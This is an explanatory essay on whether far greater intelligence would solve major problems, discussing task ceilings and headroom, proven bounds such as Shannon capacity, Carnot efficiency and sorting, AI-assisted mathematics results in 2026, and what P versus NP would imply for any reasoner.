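# Would far greater intelligence solve the world's largest problems? Near-optimal solutions, missing data and computational hardness

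## What is claimed when intelligence is said to solve the world's largest problems?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every field but still obeys the laws of physics. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether people could control such a system. Some people also expect that it could cure diseases, halt climate change, end poverty and prevent wars. Both this hope and the worry about control assume that much better thinking would bring much better results at almost anything. Several computer scientists and economists doubt that assumption, for reasons that would apply even if a superintelligence existed.

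### The optimistic claim

The best-known version of this claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the main passages in his critical review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would nearly eliminate the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, because it could deploy countermeasures against most of them or spread humanity into space so that no single disaster could wipe it out. He wrote that if it also became a "singleton", a single authority over the whole world, it would end wars, technology races and tragedies of the commons, in which many users ruin a resource they share.

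These forecasts rest on a comparison with other animals. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a very large gain in physical power. A further increase in intelligence might bring another such gain. He expects the gap between a superintelligence and a person to be more like the gap between a person and a mouse than the gap between Einstein and an ordinary person.

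People who disagree about the dangers of AI share similar hopes for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes, and argues against, a common view that everything depends on alignment, the task of giving an AI system goals acceptable to humans. On this view, humanity either fails at alignment and permanently loses power, or succeeds and then uses AI "to solve all of our other problems". Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* treats an AI takeover as science fiction, but also presents advanced AI as a tool against asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and mass starvation.

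In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. According to AI for Less Suffering, a site that catalogues the essay's claims, he concludes that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That would include cures for infectious diseases and cancers, and perhaps a doubled human lifespan.

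His evidence comes from the history of biology. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes. This history is decent evidence that ingenuity was scarce, but weaker evidence of how many such discoveries remain, because it includes only ideas that worked and omits projects that stalled for lack of instruments or patients.

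Amodei thinks intelligence needs other inputs to produce results, so his essay borrows a question from economics and asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays fixed. For example, an air force needs both pilots and planes. If the number of sorties it can fly is min(pilots, planes), each new pilot adds a sortie until there are as many pilots as planes, and after that a new pilot adds nothing. A shortage of other inputs could limit the returns to intelligence in the same way. Amodei rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He expects other factors to limit intelligence at first, and he expects it to find ways around many of them later.

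### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Davis disputes the inference from greater intelligence to greater power. He points out that brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans than in the step that produced humans, yet the earlier growth had no comparable effect. In the animal record, power stayed flat for a long time as brains grew, then jumped. Bostrom likens a superintelligence to a man among mice. Davis asks what follows if it is more like an elephant among mice, which has a far bigger brain but does not rule them. He adds that nobody has a definition of intelligence across species, let alone a useful measure. He also gives little weight to speed, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do everything the other can in ten times as long.

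The long period in which larger brains brought little benefit is a difficulty for Bostrom's argument, but it does not settle much. If the last small increase then brought a great deal, there was probably a threshold (language is an obvious candidate), and the record cannot show whether there is another above the human level.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, begins its reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, by arguing that Bostrom claims less than Davis says he does. According to MIRI, Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite or make a system omnipotent, and he offered his one-dimensional equations for the growth of intelligence only as illustrations. MIRI argues that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite being limited in many important ways, and that an AI system could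 have the same sort of advantage over humans without magic.

The reply's next argument is about speed. Light travels more than a million times faster than a nerve signal, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire, so Bostrom considers a millionfold speedup over the brain physically possible. At that rate, a group of artificial scientists would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and about 250,000 years in three months. Davis is right that a slower thinker could eventually reach the same results, but it would take many times the length of recorded history.

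Those figures count years of thinking, but research doesn't always progress as fast as thought. In an imaginary ten-year research project, four years might go to thinking and six to waiting for experiments. Thinking a million times faster would cut the four years to about two minutes but leave the six unchanged, so the project would finish less than twice as fast. MIRI acknowledges a version of this point in a note, saying that if a breakthrough requires a massive particle accelerator, building the accelerator may matter more than the speed of thought.

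The comparison between humans and chimpanzees also supports only the narrower claim that a more intelligent species can dominate a less intelligent one, not that it can solve the world's largest problems. Curing a disease requires enough intelligence to find a cure, which may be more than it takes to surpass every rival. Humans have always been far more intelligent than chimpanzees, yet for nearly all of their history they had no remedy for smallpox.

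### Chollet's ball

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, raised a different doubt, about intelligence itself, in a series of posts in March 2026. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes them in his newsletter Noahpinion. Chollet wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than a quantity like height, as people picture it. The ratio describes how efficiently a mind turns experience into usable knowledge, and the bound is the limit on that efficiency. On this view, adding intelligence is less like making a tower taller than like making a ball rounder, and a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder.

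Suppose, for illustration, that a body of evidence contains a fixed amount of information relevant to some question, and that a good human scientist extracts 80 per cent of it. A perfect reasoner would extract all of it, which is only 1.25 times as much, however fast its processor. If the scientist extracts only 1 per cent, the perfect reasoner extracts 100 times as much. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how much the scientist extracts, and Chollet's view is a conjecture about that figure. He concedes that even smart humans fall somewhat short of the bound. He also allows that machines will have other advantages, such as faster processing and unlimited memory, but thinks that people can get most of these from notebooks, computers and other external tools.

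Smith takes the conjecture seriously but doubts that it matters as much as it seems to. Even if the conversion ratio is already close to its limit, machines no cleverer than a person could bring two gains. A society can multiply what goes into the conversion by building more data centres and running more copies, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Machines could also absorb craft knowledge that no single worker holds. Smith's example is the German firm Zeiss, whose employees could not write down how they make its mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that one the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimetre.

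Smith's third and more fundamental suggestion is that nature may contain regularities too diffuse for a human to grasp or explain to a colleague, but which a machine could learn and exploit. He calls these "cloud laws" and offers human language as a likely case, since language models learned to write fluently after researchers had failed for decades to reduce language to simple rules. If such laws are common, human intelligence is much further from optimal than Chollet thinks. Mathematics already gives some reason to be cautious about assuming that humans are near the limit, because shortly before Smith wrote, an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

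### Ceilings and headroom

Much of this disagreement comes from talking about intelligence in general, and it is easier to work through one task at a time. The *ceiling* of a task is the best performance any reasoner could reach with the resources and information available. *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, use these terms to question the common assumption that there is ample headroom above human performance in nearly every field. They imagine a superintelligence whose cognitive ability, memory and computing power are limited only by physical law. They chose this extreme case because anything such a system cannot do is also impossible for every weaker system.

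Headroom, the gap between human performance and the best possible performance, can be small for two different reasons. A task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly. A careful adult never loses at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could not do better. Or a task may be so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Guessing a fair coin toss in advance is an extreme case, because people are right half the time and a superintelligence would be too. Humans can therefore be close to the best possible performance on a problem without having solved it.

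The definition includes the words "with the resources and information available", so the ceiling depends on what evidence and equipment the guesser has. If someone films the coin in flight and lets the guesser watch the first half of the toss, the ceiling rises, though nobody has become any smarter. A clever reasoner might also raise the ceiling by obtaining more evidence or better equipment.

Opinions differ widely about how much headroom there is. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns against building superintelligence, argues that there is a great deal. It says that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences, and that strong superiority on even one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. These claims may be true, but they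 concern how good a thinker could become, and a task has its own ceiling that need not rise with the thinker's ability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion also quotes, hold that chess is unusual and that AI can far exceed human performance on few real-world tasks, because in many of the others chance sets a limit that people have nearly reached. Heninger and Johnson take a position in between. They think that many tasks undoubtedly have ample headroom and that some others can be proved to have a low ceiling.

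### Four questions that often run together

Someone who says that a superintelligence would "solve" cancer or climate change is answering four questions at once. They are worth separating because a confident answer to one is little help in answering the others.

- **Where is the ceiling?** This is a question about the task, the evidence and the laws of nature. Human ability does not enter into it.

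- **How far below the ceiling are humans?** Here the relevant human is the best one, with the best tools, and preferably the best team. A machine that outdoes the average person at a task may have shown nothing about headroom.

- **What would closing the gap be worth?** Chess programs play far above any grandmaster, and the world outside chess is much as it was. A gap of one per cent, on the other hand, can be worth closing: a shipping company that spends a billion dollars a year on fuel would save ten million.

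- **What would it take besides thought?** A *bottleneck* is an input other than thinking, such as clinical trials, equipment or people's consent, that sets the pace once thinking is plentiful.

The last question is the easiest to overlook, partly because thought experiments tend to leave it out. In 2025 the blogger Dynomight wrote about a hypothetical "Being" far smarter than any human. Imagining such a pure thinker helps show what thought alone can do, but a digital system would hardly be limited to thinking. It could write and run programs, direct laboratory robots and order better instruments, so limits on what the Being could work out by thought alone would not necessarily limit what such a system could do. These actions have their own costs and delays, so the question needs a separate answer.

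When their claims are sorted this way, the disputants contradict one another less than they appear to. Chollet is talking about how far humans are below the ceiling, and Amodei's discussion of marginal returns is mostly about what the work requires besides intelligence. Davis and MIRI disagree about how much it is worth to get results sooner. That has little to do with ceilings, because a fast machine and a slow one of the same design would reach the same results given unlimited time.

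### Three limits

Three limits bear on the questions about ceilings and headroom. Some problems may already be *near-optimal*, meaning the best existing methods come so close to the ceiling that little improvement is left. Other questions are *data-limited*, meaning existing observations cannot settle them, however well anyone analyses them. Weather more than about ten days ahead is a familiar example, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until they swamp the forecast. The third limit is computational. A reasoner may have every fact it needs and still face more possible answers than any machine could search. This can happen even with everyday problems. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives the example of planning a holiday, where people typically put in some effort, settle for a plan that is good enough and never find out whether a better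 one existed.

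## How can we tell whether a problem is already solved nearly as well as it can be?

We can sometimes work out the most that a solution could be improved without finding the best one. To do this, we prove a *bound*, a level of performance that no solution can beat, and then measure the *optimality gap*, the distance between that bound and the best known solution. Suppose a delivery firm has a route of 105 km, and a mathematician proves that no route through the same stops is shorter than 100 km. The firm's route is then at most 5 per cent longer than the best one.

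The gap is the most by which the solution could still be improved. The shortest route might be 100 km, 105 km or anything in between, and a later proof that no route is shorter than 104 km would shrink the gap without shortening the route already found. A small gap therefore proves that a solution is near-optimal, but a large gap may come from either a poor solution or a poor bound. For some very large travelling-salesman problems, which ask for the shortest tour of many cities, the gap is a small fraction of one per cent.

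*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives checkers as an example of a problem where no further improvement is possible, because a program can consider all the options. Computer scientists solved the game in 2007 and found that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

### Error-correcting codes

Every radio link corrupts some of the bits it carries. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so that the receiver can recover the original message. The simplest code sends every bit three times and takes a majority vote. On a channel that flips 11 per cent of bits at random, this triples the length of the message and still leaves about 3.4 per cent of the decoded bits wrong.

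In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much better any code could do. If the sender transmits *n* bits and the channel flips each with probability *p*, there are about 2^(*n*H(*p*)) likely patterns of errors, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Each message needs its own received string for each likely pattern, or the receiver would confuse it with another message. Only 2^*n* strings of *n* bits exist, so a code can have at most about 2^(*n*(1 − H(*p*))) messages. It can therefore carry at most 1 − H(*p*) message bits per transmitted bit, which is called the channel's capacity. With 11 per cent of bits flipped the capacity is 0.5, so the sender must transmit at least two bits for every message bit. Shannon also proved that codes exist which come arbitrarily close to capacity with arbitrarily few errors, but he did not provide a practical way to build them.

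Engineers needed about half a century to come close to Shannon's limit. In 1993 a new family of codes, called turbo codes, came within about 0.7 decibels of the limit on a standard noisy radio channel, so they needed about 17 per cent more signal power than the minimum. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed a low-density parity-check code whose theoretical performance was within 0.0045 decibels, or 0.1 per cent, of the limit. Their simulation, with blocks of ten million bits, came within 0.04 decibels. On that channel, with blocks that long, even a superintelligence could save only about one per cent of the power.

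Shannon's capacity is the limit for very long blocks, but a phone that must confirm a command within milliseconds can't wait for ten million bits. A channel that flips 11 per cent of bits has a capacity of 0.5 message bits per transmitted bit. With blocks of 1,000 bits and a tolerance of one failed block in a thousand, the best possible code carries about 0.41. Comparing a short code with Shannon's capacity would therefore overestimate how much the code could be improved.

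The bound also applies only to a fixed channel. Mobile networks have become many times faster since 2001, mostly because engineers gave them more radio spectrum and more antennas, both of which raise the channel's capacity.

### Heat engines

A heat engine turns heat into work, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that its efficiency has a limit. In modern terms, an engine that takes heat *Q* from a source at absolute temperature *T*hot lowers the source's entropy by *Q*/*T*hot. Total entropy cannot fall, so the engine must release at least *Q* × *T*cold/*T*hot into its colder surroundings, and only the remainder can become work. Its efficiency can therefore be at most 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot. With burning gas at 1,800 K and surroundings at 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/1800, or 83 per cent.

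The best gas power stations use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, and they reach about 64 per cent efficiency by the industry's usual measure. A perfect engine would get about 1.3 times as much electricity from the same fuel.

No plant of this design could close all of that gap of 19 percentage points. The turbine's compressor heats the air to roughly 750 K before the fuel burns, so the fuel supplies heat at temperatures from 750 K to 1,800 K, rather than all at 1,800 K. Applying Carnot's formula to each small step in that range and averaging the results gives a maximum efficiency of 1 − 300 × ln(1800/750)/(1800 − 750), or about 75 per cent. This rough calculation reduces the gap to about 11 points.

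Carnot's limit applies only to machines that turn the fuel's energy into heat first. A fuel cell combines fuel with oxygen electrochemically and produces an electric current directly, so its limit depends instead on how much of the fuel's chemical energy is available as work. For methane, the main component of natural gas, that limit is close to 100 per cent, so 83 per cent is not the ceiling on the efficiency of generating electricity from gas. Because of other losses, good fuel cells today reach only about 60 per cent, no better than the best gas power stations.

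### Sorting

The bound on sorting takes only counting to prove. A list of *n* different items can start in any of *n*! orders (*n*! is the product of all whole numbers up to *n*). A method that compares two items at a time gets one of two answers from each comparison, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2^*k* orders. On the hardest list of a given length, such a method therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons, or roughly *n* log₂ *n* − 1.44*n*. For a million items, the bound is about 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort, a method from 1945, never needs more than 18.95 million, 2.5 per cent above the bound.

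A program can sort whole numbers without comparing them with one another. To sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100, it can keep a tally for each of the 101 possible marks, go through the list once to count how often each mark occurs, and then write the marks out from lowest to highest. Counting the marks takes about a million steps, and writing them out takes about another million.

The bound also doesn't limit the time that each comparison takes. In 2023 AlphaDev, a system from the AI company Google DeepMind, found routines that sorted short lists up to 70 per cent faster by using fewer machine instructions. On lists of more than 250,000 items the gain was about 1.7 per cent.

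A proven bound can also be very far from current performance. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how far today's chips are from Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit. The limit permits about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per arithmetic operation, a perfect conventional chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times today's figure of about 10¹³. Landauer's limit, too, applies only to the problem as stated, because a reversible computer, which never erases information, could in principle do better.

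### Does being stuck mean being near the ceiling?

Most problems have no bound of this kind, so people tend to rely on weaker evidence and infer that little is left to gain when the best experts have been stuck for decades.

Coding theory is a good test of whether a field that seems finished is near its limit, because Shannon had already established what the limit was. A 1971 meeting of specialists in Florida became known as the "coding is dead" workshop because some of them thought the field had run its course. Practical codes at the time still needed roughly twice the power of Shannon's limit, and engineers removed nearly all of that excess over the next thirty years. Robert Gallager had already described low-density parity-check codes in the early 1960s, but computers were then too slow to make much use of them.

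Matrix multiplication is a harder case, since the known bounds are much weaker. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, engineering and machine learning. The schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices, so two 2 × 2 matrices take 8. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reduced this to 7. His method still works when the entries are themselves matrices, so applying it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

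For matrices of complex numbers, 49 remained the record for 56 years. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a computer program and an automatic test keeps the versions that score best. It found a method with 48. Within weeks, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic had turned it into one that also needs 48 but does not use complex numbers. (An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47 in 2022, though only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.)

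The gain was one multiplication in 49, or 2 per cent. It may not make any program faster, because methods of this kind also need extra additions. How much we can infer from it about the room for improvement depends on the lower bounds known at the time.

| Size of the matrices | Schoolbook method | Best known in 2025 | Proven minimum in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 × 3 | 27 | 23 | 19 |
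| 4 × 4 | 64 | 48 | 34 |

Progress had stalled for decades on 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 matrices, but only the 2 × 2 method was known to use the fewest multiplications possible. The 3 × 3 record dates from 1976, and it may be optimal or a better method may need up to four fewer multiplications. For 4 × 4 matrices, the best possible method might use anywhere from the same number of multiplications as AlphaEvolve's to 29 per cent fewer.

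For very large matrices, mathematicians measure a method by the exponent in its running time. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, and Strassen's has one of about 2.81. By 2024, a long series of papers had brought the lowest known exponent down to about 2.3714. It cannot go below 2, since the answer alone has *n*² entries. Mathematicians were making progress on this version of the problem during the same decades in which they were stuck on another, although the methods with the lowest exponents are faster only for matrices far too big for any real computer.

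AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, and a better assignment strands less capacity this way. According to Google DeepMind, the new heuristic (a method that often finds good answers without a guarantee) recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. That is worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but it is weak evidence about how much improvement was possible, because Google published no bound on how much stranded capacity any scheduler could recover. The gain may be small because little capacity was recoverable or because AlphaEvolve's search missed most of what could be recovered.

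### Open problems in mathematics in 2026

Experts had also been stuck on many problems in pure mathematics, and in 2026 AI systems settled a number of them. The most careful record covers problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left many hundreds. Many of them never attracted much attention and proved easy once somebody tried, so the number solved is a poor measure of how much room for improvement there was. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore selected the 68 that looked most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026.

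Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five AI models, each given one attempt per problem with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved 5, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each, but its 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed.

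The Lean requirement probably makes these scores understate mathematical ability. Epoch AI notes that an earlier AI disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library did not yet contain a deep result the proof relied on. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, less than three months after the problems were chosen. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

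That release followed OpenAI's more famous claim, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), that an internal system had settled one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that OpenAI's solution is a shrinking vortex under a smooth external force, which answers two of the versions in the official formulation. About 10,000 AI agents working at once reached the solution after 88 hours.

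Mathematicians have accepted the theorem more readily than the paper. Those who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the proof was technically correct but found its 166 pages nearly impossible to learn from. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) then compared the paper with the Lean version and found that the two did not match. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result requires five. They conclude that the Lean code supports the theorem but gives no assurance about the written argument, which still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

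On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each group of results. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error in one of them had also affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company revised 14 others.

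In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries most about the majority that have no Lean proof. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, because the successes alone make the model look too capable.

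OpenAI said in October that its model had proved the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem, a Clay problem that asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics are mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not released.

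Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's model. Within days, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) wrote that nobody outside his team had yet reported confirming that the Lean code states the hypothesis correctly. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) later said that two Lean organisations certified the statement and the proof on 21 November. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

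### What the record shows about headroom

Even if many of the unchecked manuscripts turn out to be wrong, the fact that experts are stuck has been a poor sign in mathematics that they are close to the limit of what is possible. The best mathematicians had left important theorems unproved for decades, and machines found proofs of some for a few hundred dollars each.

Some of the room for improvement seems to have come from a shortage of people. The Yang–Mills proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that if there had been ten Balabans, "this would have been done by the 1990s." He sees no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem and guesses that a solution is far off. If Witten is right, the first half needed more labour but not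 superhuman intelligence.

Other problems were closer to being solved than they appeared. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that there had been no progress on the main result for each problem for at least a decade. Experts who read the work told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Mathematicians had also been getting closer to solving Navier–Stokes before OpenAI's announcement, and many expected it to be the next Clay problem solved.

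Computer scientists often work with limits that they believe but have not proved, and some of the 2026 claims concern these limits. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states, roughly, that a certain basic logic problem always takes exponentially long to solve on its hardest inputs. OpenAI announced a disproof in October, and Hindustan Times reported that the company had released the model's output so that experts could begin working out what it means. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the October manuscripts also include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This conjecture implies that for many problems no fast method can guarantee better approximate answers than known methods do, unless every problem in a very large class has a fast solution. If both claims survive checking, computer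 scientists will have to give up the first assumed limit but can keep the second. Neither claim affects Shannon's limit or the bound on sorting, because those are proved.

Mathematics, however, is an unusually good place to look for room for improvement. Solving an open problem requires no information beyond its statement and known theorems, so no solver has to wait for new observations. Software can check a proof in hours or days. A failed attempt uses only computing time, which is why Epoch AI could make 172 of them on problems that Astra never solved. A cancer researcher with 172 candidate drugs would need laboratories, patients and years to learn which of them failed, and some results would still be ambiguous. Success at finding proofs is therefore weak evidence of how much better anyone could do at finding drugs.

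### Problems without a proven bound

Few social or medical problems have a useful proven bound on how good a solution can be. Proving one requires an exact description of every permitted solution and an exact measure of success. Shannon had both, because a code is a set of strings and its performance is a number. But nobody can list every possible treatment for a disease together with its effect on the body.

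Trivial bounds don't show how close a solution is to the best attainable one. No treatment can cure more than 100 per cent of patients, so a treatment that cures 60 per cent can be improved on by at most 40 points. That limit is the same whether the best attainable treatment would cure 61 per cent or 99 per cent.

Comparisons can sometimes take the place of a bound. If one hospital loses half as many patients after an operation as another with similar patients, equipment and staff, the worse hospital has room to improve. The better one may too, but we can't tell from this comparison. Comparisons also can't show whether the best performer in the world could improve, because there is no better one to compare it with.

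Social science has a few proven bounds. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that when voters rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. The conditions include that no single voter always decides the result, and that the order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two. Greater intelligence could not produce such a rule. But the theorem does not cover elections in which voters give each candidate a score, and it sets no limit on how well a country could be governed.

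For most questions of policy and medicine, then, "near-optimal" is a conjecture. One example is Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people already do many real-world tasks nearly as well as chance allows. They may well be right about some of those tasks, but showing it would require measuring how much of the outcome is due to chance, without assuming that whatever experts failed to predict was unpredictable.

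## What would P versus NP, settled either way, imply for any reasoner?

A delivery planner may know every address and the length of every road and still not find the shortest route, because there are too many routes to compare. P versus NP is the question of whether a clever enough method could always avoid such a search. Computer scientists have tried to answer it since 1971, and the Clay Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. The question matters for superintelligence because it covers every method a computer could follow, including ones no human would think of.

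### Finding answers and checking them

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Each letter in the formula stands for a statement that is either true or false. For example, the formula (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C) is true if all three brackets are true, which happens when A and C are true and B is false. Anyone can check this by reading through the formula once. The obvious way to find such a choice for a formula with *n* letters is to try all 2^*n* combinations.

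*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the proof is a choice of values that makes the formula true. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can find the answer needs no proof. The open question is whether NP contains any problems that are not in P.

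A "no" answer may have no short proof. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this with a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a tour 855,597 units long in March 2003, and a computer can add up its length in a moment. Proving that no tour was shorter took researchers until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer.

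A *reduction* is a quick translation of one problem into another. Suppose a school must fit its exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. To turn this into a formula, we give each exam three letters, one for each slot. For each exam, we write a bracket meaning "slot 1 or slot 2 or slot 3". For each slot and each pair of exams that share a pupil, we add a bracket meaning "the first exam is not in this slot, or the second is not". Some choice of values makes every bracket true exactly when a timetable exists, so a fast method for SAT would also give a fast method for drawing up timetables.

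In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP translates into SAT. A program that checks proofs works in simple steps, and a formula can describe each bit of its memory at each step. We can write the formula so that it can be satisfied only if some proof would make the program answer yes.

A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP translates into it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP itself. SAT is NP-complete, and so is the three-slot timetable problem, because SAT translates into it. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard but not in NP, because its answer is a route rather than yes or no. Researchers have identified thousands of NP-complete problems, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

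Michael Sipser, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), once tried to prove that no fast method can tell whether a number is composite, that is, not prime. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) quotes his account. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts that three researchers in Kanpur found such a method in 2002, so Sipser had picked a problem that could not separate P from NP. Nobody can make that mistake with an NP-complete problem, because if anything in NP lies outside P, every NP-complete problem does.

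### How fast the work grows

The largest supercomputers do roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, 2^*n* steps take about one second when *n* is 60 and about 40,000 years when *n* is 100. With a task that takes 2^*n* steps, a faster machine can handle only a slightly larger *n*. The table gives the largest input that a machine could handle in one second.

| Steps per second | Largest *n* when the cost is *n*³ | Largest *n* when the cost is 2^*n* |
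|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000 | 59 |
| 10²⁴ | 100,000,000 | 79 |
| 10³⁰ | 10,000,000,000 | 99 |

Each millionfold increase in speed multiplies *n* by 100 in the middle column and adds 20 to it in the last.

Physics limits brute-force search. Under Landauer's limit, a conventional room-temperature computer that used the Sun's entire output and erased one bit per step could complete at most about 4 × 10⁵⁴ steps in a year. That is enough to try every combination of values for 181 true/false variables, at one step each, but industrial SAT problems often have millions of variables.

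To solve large problems of this kind, a superintelligence would therefore need a better method. Better methods exist. Before 2026, the best ones for 3-SAT, the version with three letters in each bracket, took about 1.31^*n* steps on the hardest formulas. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, these methods raise the largest *n* from 59 to about 155, and a machine a million times faster adds about 52 more. Ingenuity has brought a real gain, but the number of steps still grows exponentially.

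### If P ≠ NP

If P and NP differ, no program solves an NP-complete problem correctly on every input in polynomial time. For any fixed power of the input length *n*, every program that is always right takes more than that many steps on some inputs.

A proof that P ≠ NP would apply to a superintelligence as much as to any other computer, because whatever insight an AI system has comes from a program running on a machine. It would probably apply to people too, as long as an ordinary computer could in principle simulate a brain without an exponential slowdown.

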